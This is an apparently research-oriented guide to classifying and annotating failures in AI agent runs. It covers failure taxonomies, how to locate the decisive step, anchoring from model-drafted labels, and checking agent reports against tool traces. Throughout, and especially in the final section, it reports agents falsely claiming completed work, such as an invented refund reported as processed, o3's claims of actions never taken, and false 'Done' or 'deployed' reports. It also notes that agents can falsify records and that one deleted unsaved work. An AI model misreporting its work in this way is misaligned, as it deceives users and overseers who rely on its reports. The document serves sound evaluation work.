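Researchers use the term saturation for the point at which reading more runs reveals no new kinds of failure. It is weaker evidence that the list of categories is complete than it sounds. A failure that occurs in 11% of runs still has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 25 runs, and a failure that occurs in 2% of runs has about the same chance of not appearing in 150. A 2% failure rate would affect 20,000 bookings a year at an airline whose agent handles a million.

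### MAST and its kappa of 0.88

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers teams of agents in which, for example, one writes code and another tests it. Six experts read 150 runs from five such systems, each spending more than 20 hours, until new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. The table lists the kinds they found. In many later studies, researchers have reused MAST or compared their work with it.

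| Group | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against the agent's own reasoning |
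| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking the result incompletely or not at all; checking it incorrectly |

Three annotators tested the categories in three rounds of five runs each. They labelled the runs separately, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions involved. The resulting kappa was 0.88.

This is good evidence that people who know the categories well can apply them in the same way, but it rests on only 15 runs. A failure that occurs in one run in 20 would appear less than once in a sample that size, on average. The figure therefore mostly reflects agreement on common failures, and we can't tell from it whether reviewers agree on each of the 14 categories. The annotators had also discussed the definitions between rounds, so newcomers might agree less often. Agreement also doesn't show that the list is complete, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that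 it is.

The kappa also doesn't apply to the much larger data set published with MAST, which has more than 1,600 runs labelled by a language model. The model's agreement with human labels was 0.77. The categories came from the 150 runs, although later articles sometimes say they came from the 1,600.

### Marking errors at single steps

A MAST label applies to a whole run, so a developer who learns that the agent failed to check its work still has to find where in 50 steps that happened. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) instead had annotators mark errors at individual steps. Their 148 runs came from agents that answered questions by searching the web and agents that fixed software bugs.

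Four annotators with debugging experience went through each run step by step. For each error, they recorded its step, category and impact (low, medium or high), along with the evidence and a description. They found 841 errors, nearly six per run. The taxonomy's 20 categories cover errors in the agent's reasoning and planning and in the software around it. A developer can therefore tell an agent that chose the wrong tool from one whose tool was down, which is hard to do with MAST.

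Annotating a run in this much detail took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours.

Deshpande and colleagues report that reviewers changed 5% to 6% of the annotated steps, which they treat as a sign of high agreement. They don't report a kappa. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently.

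Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of all errors, but the researchers had deliberately given the bug-fixing agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to produce more errors. The 42% is therefore a poor guide to how agents fail in ordinary use.

### Failures that developers complained about

MAST and TRAIL use runs on prepared tasks. Tang and colleagues instead studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work, across 1,639 projects. There was no expected result to compare with, so they counted a failure only if the developer objected to or corrected something in the conversation. The data therefore leaves out failures that developers never noticed or fixed by hand without mentioning them.

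A language model read the sessions and recorded each apparent failure, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, a model checked whether the quotations supported each record and rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 records. In about 42% of the rejected records, the first pass had mostly applied its own standards to behaviour that the developer never complained about.

The other 58% depended on something the log couldn't show. The largest group, roughly 4,900 records, were reports that an agent hadn't carried out an action, when the relevant tool calls or file edits could have happened outside the saved chat. A person reviewing an exported conversation could easily make the same mistake. Other records treated work as the agent's failure to finish when the session had ended, or relied on project files that weren't in the log. Two experts read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be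 real failures.

Two researchers developed the codebook over three rounds. In the first, they separately wrote labels for 100 records and combined them into a draft. The model then applied this draft to all the records, and the researchers read ten from each category to look for definitions that needed changing, paying particular attention to the catch-all categories. In the second round, they clarified four categories. In the third, they merged "inconsistent instruction", which covered only 0.11% of records, into "underspecified instruction".

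The finished codebook covers four separate aspects of each failure: the symptom (what the agent did wrong), the cause (why), the outcome (the damage) and the resolution (whether anyone fixed the problem, and who did). The most common symptoms were breaking a rule the developer had stated (38%), misreading what the developer wanted (27%) and misreporting the agent's own work (23%). Some records had more than one symptom.

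### One refund under three taxonomies

A reviewer could reasonably label the invented refund run, in which the agent reported a failed $240 refund as processed and promised an email, like this:

| Taxonomy | Labels | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Stopping too early; checking the result incompletely or not at all | A check before the agent closes the conversation |
| TRAIL | Refund call: service error. Closing message: misinterpreted tool output (refund) and tool-related hallucination (email) | The refund service, and the way the agent handles errors |
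| Tang and colleagues | Symptom: inaccurate self-reporting. Cause: cannot determine. Outcome: effort and trust only. Resolution: unknown | The way the agent reports its work |

None of these is wrong, but they would lead the developer to look for the problem in different places. MAST has no category for telling the customer something false. "Stopping too early" would arguably also fit the version in which the agent admits that the refund failed.

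In TRAIL, the refund call's label changes to "authentication error" if the error message says that the agent's credentials have expired. The reviewer also has to decide whether the agent misread the error or ignored it and invented a result, and the trace may not show which. The label for the email is correct only if no other system sends one.

Tang and colleagues' labels apply only if the customer writes back to complain, so they would miss false reports that customers believe and never question. Their damage scale also fits poorly here because it measures harm to code and other systems. It gives a customer who is missing $240 the same grade as a developer who wasted ten minutes on a wrong suggestion.

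Even within one taxonomy, a reviewer's choice of category can depend on where they learned the taxonomy. Sebin and colleagues describe MAST's "incorrect verification" as "hallucinating success". Someone who had read only their article might well choose that category for the refund run, although the trace contains no sign that the agent checked anything.

### Symptom or cause

Developers want to know the cause of a failure so they can fix it, but reviewers seem to agree more about symptoms. In Tang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled the same 100 records. They gave the same answer for the symptom on 79% of records, for the cause on 65%, and for whether the failure had been resolved on 92%.

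Much of the 92% agreement on resolution could arise by chance, because the answer was "unknown" for about nine records in ten across the full data. Corrected for chance, the agreement is a kappa of very roughly 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how many failures in the sample were resolved. Similar estimates give a kappa of about 0.75 for symptom and 0.55 for cause. Resolution may therefore not be much easier to judge than cause, but agreement is still higher for symptom than for cause.

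This gap makes sense because reviewers can read the refund error and the false message in the trace, but they may not be able to tell why the agent wrote the message. It might have misread the error, lost track of it, or learned in training that people reward good news, and one trace could be consistent with all three. Tang and colleagues told their model to choose "cannot determine" rather than guess, and it did so for 27% of all failures and 48% of those involving inaccurate self-reporting.

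Some labels that look like causes are also closer to restatements of the failure. The most common cause in the study, at 36%, was "instruction-following failure", which means the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and nothing more specific explains why. It accounted for 74% of the cases in which an agent broke a stated rule, where the label gives a developer little information beyond the fact that the rule was broken.

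Shah and colleagues had better evidence because they worked from reports paired with the code changes that fixed the faults, and they could often see the cause in those changes. They classified faults separately by type (34 categories), symptom (12) and cause (12). The most common causes, such as data in a format that another program didn't expect (28%), are specific enough to act on.

An airline could get similar evidence by changing one thing and rerunning the task. If a clearer error message from the refund tool stops the false reports, the old message was probably part of the cause. Until someone runs such a test, it seems best to label the symptom of every failed run and treat the cause as a guess to test.

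### How many labels, and how many categories

Giving each run a single label keeps the totals simple but forces reviewers to choose one failure when a run has several. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discussed a question before answering, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. One debate might begin with misused evidence, continue with an ignored objection and end with the models agreeing too soon on the wrong answer. They therefore allowed several labels per debate, each tied to its own evidence.

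When a failed run has several labels, some may not be reasons for the failure. To check this, Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that had ended with the right answer, using instructions that hid the outcome. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. "Persistent wrong framing", in which the group sticks with a mistaken view of the question, appeared in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones, so it is a much better candidate for fixing than reasoning errors.

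Sebin and colleagues found the same thing when they applied MAST to 310 ITBench runs. More than 90% of the successful runs by the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps. This is not surprising, because engineers also check the same reading several times to see whether a system is recovering. A team that labelled only failed runs might have spent weeks trying to remove the repetition.

They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, another 2026 study that used MAST on IT investigations, covers the same three models. It found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, compared with 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs probably comes from the category itself. An agent that declares success in a failed run has verified its work incorrectly almost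 by definition, while the same careless check in a successful run is easy to overlook.

The number of categories is a separate decision. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed 45 categories for agents that carry out scientific research projects from first idea to written paper. They ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 tasks, for 800 runs in total. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs over five rounds, revising the taxonomy as they went, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the last round. If they used the same 50 runs each time, some of that agreement may come from having already discussed them.

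Fei and colleagues also found that reviewers agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as a program that contradicts the written report, than on failures of judgement, such as never considering a second hypothesis. The researchers therefore have less confidence in the 13 categories for shallow thinking and poor adaptability, which account for 27.6% of all recorded failures.

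This weakens the study's main conclusion, that agents can't monitor and correct their own work, since much of the support for it comes from those 13 categories. But the most common category is better supported than the rest. In 82.5% of runs, the agent wrote down a serious flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged, which a reviewer can check by finding both passages.

A long list also produces nearly empty categories. Of the 12,712 cases, one of the 45 categories had only one and another had three, too few to test whether reviewers agree on them. Merging such categories is often sensible, but a rare failure may deserve its own category if it does serious harm. Tang and colleagues found only 11 failures with damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, an agent deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history.

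Broad groups with narrower categories inside them are a reasonable compromise. In Pitre and colleagues' study, three people labelled each of 200 failed debates. The average overlap between their labels was 0.82 for the six broad groups and 0.73 for the narrower categories. The 0.82 isn't corrected for chance, though, and one of the six groups applied to 94.9% of failed debates, so some of the overlap was easy to achieve. A team could report the broad groups and use the narrower categories to look for examples.

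### The catch-all

Every taxonomy also needs an "other" category for failures that don't fit elsewhere. Without one, reviewers force these failures into the nearest category, and nobody finds out that a category is missing. Tang and colleagues required a short description with every use of "other" so that they could spot new patterns. They also kept "other" separate from "cannot determine". Frequent use of "other" means that the codebook needs a new category, while the logs need more detail if reviewers often choose "cannot determine".

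The model labelled only 0.34% of the records "other". This could mean that the categories cover nearly everything, or that the model put records in categories that fit poorly instead of using "other".

Pitre and colleagues used a better test of coverage because their annotators could report problems that weren't in the taxonomy. The annotators described in their own words what had gone wrong in each of the 200 debates before they saw the categories. The researchers could then match 93.4% of the descriptions to a narrow category and 98.1% to a broad group. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers were matching descriptions to their own taxonomy and almost anything fits a group as broad as "reasoning". Any team could copy this test by giving ten runs to a colleague who has never seen its codebook.

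### Whether categories transfer

A taxonomy built from one set of agents may not fit a different set, and agents change quickly. MAST's 150 runs came from systems and models that developers have since replaced. TRAIL used o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are also far behind current models.

There is some evidence that the categories still work after such changes. When Cemri and colleagues tried MAST on systems they hadn't used to build it, agreement between people was still 0.79. Sebin and colleagues applied it to newer models doing a different kind of work and found that the labels distinguished the models usefully. Failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash had 2.6 kinds of failure on average, while those by GPT-OSS-120B had 5.3. But they don't report whether people agreed on these labels, so their results show that MAST can be useful elsewhere, but not that it is reliable there.

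*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found gaps in MAST by studying agents that work for different parties and keep their information private. Three of MAST's categories (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) have no counterpart there, because they assume that the agents share one process. Some new failures, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job, have no equivalent in MAST. Pitre and colleagues similarly warn that their categories, which come from debates, may miss failures in agents that work mainly through tools and files.

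People can also reuse a category's code but change its meaning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched three failures to MAST, and two fitted well. In the third, agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates. The paper chose code 2.4 as the closest match and described it as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target. In MAST, 2.4 means withholding information, so combining the two studies' counts for that code would mix different failures.

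The share of failures in each category goes out of date much faster than the categories do. Fei and colleagues found largely the same common failures in all eight of their combinations, but the rate of runs with invented results ranged from 3 in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. In Tang and colleagues' data, failures per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code's share of the remaining failures shrank, while the shares of broken rules and inaccurate self-reporting grew. The rise in inaccurate self-reporting is less certain because it wasn't statistically significant in either code editors or command-line tools alone.

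MAST's percentages have changed between versions of the paper. For this reason, *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks for teams of agents, leaves out the figures for individual failures.

The objection is right about published percentages, which a team shouldn't use to decide what to fix in its own agent. It is only partly right about the categories, and it doesn't apply to the procedure, which a team can repeat. An airline could write free notes on 50 of its own runs before checking MAST or TRAIL for failures it might have missed. When it changes the model or adds a tool, such as one that issues travel vouchers, it should read another batch without the codebook, because the old categories can't include mistakes the agent couldn't make before.

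## The review form for an agent run

A failure category is more useful when the reviewer also records where in the run the failure happened, but since 2025 many runs have been too long for reviewers to find the place easily. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The average run had 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (words or parts of words), about as much text as a short novel. The median was 43 messages, and the longest run had 404. About three quarters of the text was search results and web pages, and the agent's mistake could be in a single sentence between them.

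### A completed form

Here is a fuller log of the invented refund run. The airline's rules require the agent to refund the payment the customer originally made, and to pass any refund it can't complete to the refunds desk.

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | Payment A: $240 fare. Payment B: $30 seat fee |
| 2 | Cancels the booking | Success |
| 3 | Requests a $240 refund of payment B | Request received |
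| 4 | Checks the request | Rejected: amount exceeds payment |
| 5 | Requests a $240 refund of payment A | Error: only one automatic request per booking |
| 6 | Tells the customer that the booking is cancelled, the refund is processed and an email is on its way | Conversation ends |

A reviewer with access to the database could complete the form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Cancel the booking and refund the $240 fare |
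| Rules given to the agent | Refund the original payment; pass failed refunds to the refunds desk |
| Outcome | Failed: booking cancelled, no refund in the database |
| Failure categories | Wrong tool input (step 3); contradicted completion claim (step 6) |
| Decisive step | Step 3 if traced back from the missing refund; step 6 if the first failure the agent never recovered from |
| First visible sign | Step 4 |
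| Supporting excerpts | Step 5 result: "only one automatic request per booking". Step 6 message: "your refund is processed" |
| Severity | High: the customer is owed $240 and has been told not to expect a problem |
| Confidence | High for the outcome, medium for the decisive step |
| Cannot tell | Whether an email went out. The mail server's log would settle this |

The form should include the rules because they change the verdict. Without them, a reviewer would mark step 6 only as containing a false statement and miss that the agent should have passed the case to a person at that step. Each category has its own step number because a developer would fix the wrong payment and the false message separately.

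Excerpts from the run make a label quick to check, because a second person can read two or three steps instead of the whole run. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators labeled failures by agents that operate a desktop computer, and they had to cite the steps that supported each label. But excerpts can't show what the reviewer overlooked, so checking them doesn't replace a second full reading.

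Severity should describe the harm to the customer, which can be large even when the agent's mistake is small. Confidence is more useful when the reviewer rates it separately for each answer, since they may be able to confirm the outcome from the database but still be unsure which step was decisive.

### Room for "cannot tell"

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts label Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, the experts named the responsible agent, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They also marked the labels they were unsure about, between 15% and 30% depending on the expert. But the guideline required them to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

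Liang and colleagues removed such runs instead. Their annotators started with 1,674 runs that a model had marked as wrong and discarded 431, about a quarter. Some of these had acceptable answers, some had logs that lacked the decisive evidence, and some had several equally important errors. Discarding them is better than forcing a guess, but the remaining runs are probably easier to diagnose than failed runs in general.

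A team reviewing its own agent should keep the difficult runs and record why they are difficult, because a run may have no single decisive step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. In 34 of those runs, the model identified a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

The form also needs an option for failures outside the agent. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one well-known system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so the finding doesn't depend on their model's judgement. The experts had attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the one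 whose request was blocked. Some of those agents may well have made serious mistakes earlier, but a developer reading only the labels would not learn about the filter.

### Three ways to choose the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues introduced the task of naming the step responsible for a failure. They call a step decisive if correcting the agent's action there, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the refund run, the decisive step is step 3, because a request to refund payment A would presumably have gone through.

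The experts' instructions didn't quite match this definition. The experts had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then one of that agent's steps, which could rule out an earlier decisive mistake by another agent. Their labels are also judgements from the logs about what would have happened.

Later studies chose the step differently. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the first unrecoverable failure. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later corrected. They then worked backward from the end to find the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered. In the refund run, the agent corrected its choice of payment at step 5 and could still have passed the case to the refunds desk. It didn't, so step 6 is decisive. Another reviewer might object that the agent never fully recovered from step 3, which had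 used up the only automatic request. The codebook therefore needs a rule for what counts as recovery.

In *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, the annotator started from the failed test, found the step that produced the error, and asked which earlier decision had led to it. The annotator repeated this until the preceding steps contained no error or the cause was unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. In the refund run, the missing refund traces back to the refusal at step 5, then to the rejected request, and finally to the choice of payment B at step 3.

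Two annotators separately labelled a random 15% of the CodeTracer runs, and Cohen's kappa for the decisive step was 0.73. Chance agreement is low when people choose one step out of dozens, so they probably chose the same step about three quarters of the time. That is quite good for such a fine judgement, but about one label in four would depend on the annotator.

The step where a failure becomes visible can come much later than the step that caused it. Hu and colleagues recorded both, and defined the root cause as the earliest action that the agent didn't undo and without which it could still have completed the task. In one run, a user asked for his usual restaurant order. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, but the failure became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The median gap was 17 steps. Of the 602 failures that became visible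 during the run, 60% did so only at the final step. In the refund run, the first visible sign is the rejection at step 4.

Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 Who&When runs using a different definition from the original experts' and chose the same step in only 16. In one run, the experts had blamed an early step where an agent couldn't open some documents. The system got round this by switching to a different agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Some of the 28 mismatches may be ordinary disagreement, since two groups of reviewers using the same definition wouldn't always match either.

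Wang and colleagues compared their model's labels with the experts' on 88 Who&When runs. They were looking for the earliest fault that led to the failure. The model chose the same step as the experts in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When the model chose an earlier step, the agents had usually already written a wrong assumption into their plan, and the experts had marked the later step where an agent acted on it. The study does not report how well people would agree with the model.

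The best definition depends on the developer's goal. The origin of a mistake helps the developer prevent it, and the first visible sign shows where an automatic check could have caught it. The first unrecovered failure shows where the agent should have acted differently, even after the earlier mistakes. If the form has room for only one step, it should state the chosen definition next to the box.

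### What counts as a step

Step numbers also depend on how the software divides the log. In CodeTracer, each executed command is a step. SearchAuditor numbers every message, including tool results, but annotators can choose only the agent's own messages. The Who&When guideline starts counting at 0, so a reviewer who starts at 1 will number every step one too high. A gap of 17 steps in one study therefore isn't directly comparable to a gap of 17 in another.

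Agents that delegate work to other agents cause a further problem, because one step can contain a series of smaller ones. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts six log formats into a nested list, with delegated work indented under the step that requested it. If a step contains smaller steps, the tool excludes the outer step from labelling so that nobody labels the same work twice.

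Their example is a run that ends with the right answer. A coordinating agent asks two workers for information about an American actor, and one of them runs eight useless search cycles. When the coordinator later asks whether a certain man is an actor, the other worker's reasoning describes a software engineer, but its answer is "yes". The nested list shows this contradiction as a step that the reviewer can label, whereas a flat list of messages between agents would show only the "yes".

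Annotrace keeps the task and the agent's final answer in view while the reviewer scrolls. Its questions can depend on earlier answers, so a team could ask "what went wrong?" only when the reviewer has marked a step as critical. This saves time but leaves smaller faults without a category.

Some tools also help reviewers remember the codebook. Potato's *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)* describes a form that comes with the 14 MAST categories and shows each one's definition when the reviewer points at it.

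### Drafts by a model

Reading runs in full takes a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent about 84 hours on 184 runs, or 27 minutes each, and Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run. At 24 minutes each, reading all 1,243 SearchAuditor runs once would take about 500 hours.

To save time, Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read each run and propose a few places where the decisive error might be, with a reason and a category for each. One of four annotators then checked the proposals against the log and could move, relabel or reject them.

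The printed guideline told annotators to trace the final answer back through the evidence and then read forward to the first harmful commitment. They had to work only from the log and could not search the web. If a tool call was faulty, they marked the message that made it. If the call was reasonable but the agent misread the result, they marked the first message that misused that result. An unhelpful search counted as the decisive error only if it set the direction that led to the failure.

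Annotators also marked the smallest range of messages that included every equally defensible choice, averaging 4.3 messages. Other teams could do the same to distinguish reviewers who chose neighbouring steps from those who blamed different events.

Only one person labelled each run, so the labels don't show how often two people would have chosen the same step. The guideline barred annotators from using the correct answer to justify a label, but the model had that answer when it made its proposals. A search that was sensible at the time can look like a mistake to someone who knows what the agent should have found, and a proposal based on that knowledge can still influence the annotator.

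In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used more human labour to review command-line coding agents. The same Claude model drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and then two people separately reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs in full. They labelled the decisive error (median about step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12), and the first visible sign of failure (about step 16). Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label.

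### Agreement from a shared draft

Those kappas are higher than CodeTracer's 0.73, but this doesn't show that the labels are more accurate. The tasks and definitions were different, and both reviewers started from the same draft. People tend to stay close to a suggested answer, which psychologists call anchoring. If two reviewers anchor on the same suggestion, they will agree more often whether or not it is right.

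Suppose a model drafts the decisive step for 100 runs and gets 40 wrong. Two reviewers work independently. Neither changes a correct draft to a wrong one, and each catches half of the wrong drafts. Both reviewers correct 10 of the 40 errors, both miss another 10, and only one of them catches each of the remaining 20. Each reviewer is therefore right on 80 runs, and the two agree with each other on 80.

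Now suppose the same reviewers work without a draft, are still right on 80 runs each, and rarely make the same mistake. They would agree on only about 64 runs, the ones they both got right. The draft has raised their agreement by 16 points without improving either reviewer's accuracy.

The final labels can even be worse with the draft. If the team chooses the correct label whenever at least one reviewer has it, it ends up with 90 correct labels using the draft and about 96 without it. With the draft, both reviewers miss the same 10 errors, so they appear to agree and nobody discusses them.

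These numbers are invented, but experiments have found harmful anchoring in similar work. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak et al., 2016) studied people who corrected a program's grammatical analysis of sentences. The corrected labels stayed too close to the program's output, were worse than labels based on human work, and made the program look more accurate than it was. A good draft could instead make reviewers more accurate by pointing them to evidence they would have missed.

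The same thing could happen when a team uses corrected drafts to evaluate the model that wrote them. The Potato documentation suggests having a model propose failure categories and people correct them, then calculating the model's agreement with those people to see where it is reliable. If reviewers saw the proposals first, the measured agreement will probably be too high.

### A blind control sample

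A team can test for anchoring by having reviewers label a random sample of runs without the model's draft labels. The model still drafts labels for these runs, but nobody sees its drafts until the reviewers have finished.

The team should then compare how often reviewers choose the model's answer in ordinary runs and in control runs. Suppose they keep the drafted step on 90% of ordinary runs, but choose the same step as the hidden draft on only 60% of 50 control runs. The 60% could plausibly be anything from about 46% to 74%, so the gap would be convincing evidence that the drafts influence reviewers. The team should also compare agreement between reviewers on both sets of runs, because the control runs give a better estimate of how consistently people apply the codebook by themselves.

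This wouldn't show whether the influence was good or bad. Someone would still have to find out which labels are right, perhaps by having a careful third reader examine the runs where the blind label and the hidden draft differ. Rerunning the task with the suspected step corrected gives stronger evidence, but one rerun isn't enough because an agent may behave differently each time. Another option is to put deliberate errors into a few drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

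Liang and colleagues used a blind check in a different part of their study, where a model graded proposed repairs. An independent annotator judged 872 requirements without seeing the model's verdicts, and the judgements were final before the researchers compared them with the model's. Overall agreement was 91.6%, but the annotator would have passed 27% of the requirements that the model had failed. Some of those disagreements might not have appeared if the annotator had been asked to confirm the model's verdicts. The same design would work for checking decisive steps.

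### Hiding the model's name and the outcome

Reviewers may also have expectations about particular models. In CodeTracer, each annotator received every run on a given task, covering 15 combinations of model and agent software. This way, the annotator gets to know the task well, and an unusually strict annotator is equally strict with every model. But someone who has just read three careless runs by one model may be quicker to find fault with its fourth. A team can reduce this bias by removing model names from the logs, including places where the agent names itself, and by shuffling the order of the runs.

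Hiding the outcome is harder, because reviewers can't look for the cause of a failure without knowing that there was one. But they can work in two stages, first marking anything that looks wrong without knowing how the run ended, then seeing the outcome and choosing the decisive step. Barke and colleagues' procedure already separates these tasks, so it would be easy to adapt. The log shown in the first stage should stop before the final message, and the sample should include successful runs, or reviewers will soon assume that every run failed.

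Without this precaution, the outcome can affect how reviewers judge ordinary behaviour. If the airline had accepted the second refund request, a reviewer might have praised the agent for checking and trying again, but because the request failed, the same steps may look like careless guessing.

### Pilots and second labels

A pilot tests the form as well as the reviewers. When Wang and colleagues tried their form on 20 runs of different lengths, they found 14 places where its options didn't fit. For instance, some runs reached the right answer by a faulty process, and in others the log already contained evidence against a mistake before the agent made it. They added values and rules to the form, then converted the pilot records to the new version, although labelling those runs again would have been safer.

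Studies vary in how many runs they label twice. Zhao and colleagues labeled all of their failed runs twice, Li and colleagues 15%, and Liang and colleagues none. Hu and colleagues labeled 30% of the runs by three of their agents twice and had a third person settle disagreements. They report agreement only on whether the agent completed the task (kappa between 0.77 and 0.88), so these figures don't show how reliable their root-cause step labels are.

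The number of runs labeled by two reviewers matters more than the percentage. If the reviewers choose the same step on 75% of runs, the margin of error is about 15 points with 30 runs and 6 points with 200. A small team might therefore need to label every run twice, while 15% could be plenty for a large team. The runs labeled twice should be a random sample. Severe or doubtful cases also merit a second opinion, but including them in the agreement figure would probably make agreement look worse than it is for ordinary runs.

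### Settling disagreements

In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts discussed doubtful labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Each expert then checked some of another's work. Discussion can bring out evidence that one person missed, but the most senior or stubborn person may also win. A third reviewer who reads the run before seeing the two answers is less exposed to that pressure. If two reviewers chose different steps because they understood "recover" differently, a third opinion won't help, and the team needs to clarify the codebook and check earlier labels that the new rule affects.

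The team should keep the original labels whichever method it uses. Annotrace records whether a person or a model produced each answer, and a model's suggestion never overwrites a person's decision. Once someone edits a suggestion, it counts as that person's answer. A team that wants to measure anchoring should also save the unedited suggestion and note whether the reviewer had seen it.

For the refund run, the saved record might show that the model's draft answer was step 6, one reviewer kept it, the other chose step 3, and a third person settled on step 3 because the codebook's rule is to record the origin. If the record contained only "step 3", nobody could tell that the reviewers had disagreed or calculate how often the model's drafts were wrong.

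## Checking the final report against the tool trace

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 that claimed to have taken actions it never took. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Researchers have since compared thousands of agent reports with the records behind them. Their headline rates of false reporting range from about 2% to 80%, mostly because they counted different things.

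### From sentences to verdicts

The reviewer starts by splitting the report into claims. In a sample of coding agents' reports that Yang and colleagues checked, reports made an average of nearly six claims that the records could confirm or refute. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts as a claim any statement about what the agent did, what works or what it verified, including statements in documentation and descriptions of code changes. It excludes questions, plans and clearly labelled estimates. It also treats an admission as covering only the gap it names, so "I couldn't test the browser UI" covers an untested page, but "let me know if you hit issues" doesn't cover any gap because it names none.

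The reviewer then finds the records relevant to each claim and checks that they concern the same object, conditions and version as the claim before marking it supported, contradicted or not established. The table applies this to the fuller log of the invented refund run, in which the agent first requested a refund of the wrong payment.

| Claim | Record that seems relevant | Does it match? | Verdict |
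|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is cancelled | Step 2: success | Same booking, and no later step reverses it | Supported |
| The refund is processed | Step 3: request received | Wrong payment, and step 4 shows a rejection. The request for the right payment failed at step 5 | Contradicted |
| A confirmation email is on its way | None | Nothing to compare | Not established |

A reviewer who searches the trace for "refund" finds step 3 first and could mistake "request received" for support. That message concerns the $30 seat fee, and the next step shows that the request failed. The error at step 5 is stronger evidence than a lost connection would be, because it includes a reason for refusing the request.

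Reviewers also need to know who wrote each record. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the answer comes back as a tool result, but it is a report written by a model, and the reviewer needs the second agent's trace to check it. The system card (safety document) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Agents can also falsify records, so a team should capture them somewhere the agent can't reach.

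### Real work behind a false claim

An agent that makes a false claim in its report has often done real work too. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a software project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

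The agent did merge, test and push the code, so a report listing only those steps would have been true. "Done" was false because the user had asked for an updated pull request, which a reviewer can learn only from the user's request. More tests wouldn't have caught the error, since they check the code and not where the agent pushed it. A reviewer can settle the claim by looking at the latest version of the code attached to the pull request. After the user complained, the agent made another push that didn't update the pull request, then found the right copy.

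A difference between the conditions tested and the conditions reported can be just as easy to miss. Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start, using a stand-in for its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. An accurate report would have said that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had tried it in the real program.

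Records can also describe an older version of the work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it tested the previous version, and the new one hadn't started running.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) describes a similar case from a study in which coding agents built other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A reviewer who found a successful test in the trace and stopped there would have accepted the claim.

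### Separate labels for the action and the report

A failed action and a false report of it are different faults, so a reviewer should label them separately. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to agent runs, most of them synthetic. It labels each risky step with its own type of error, so one run can have several labels.

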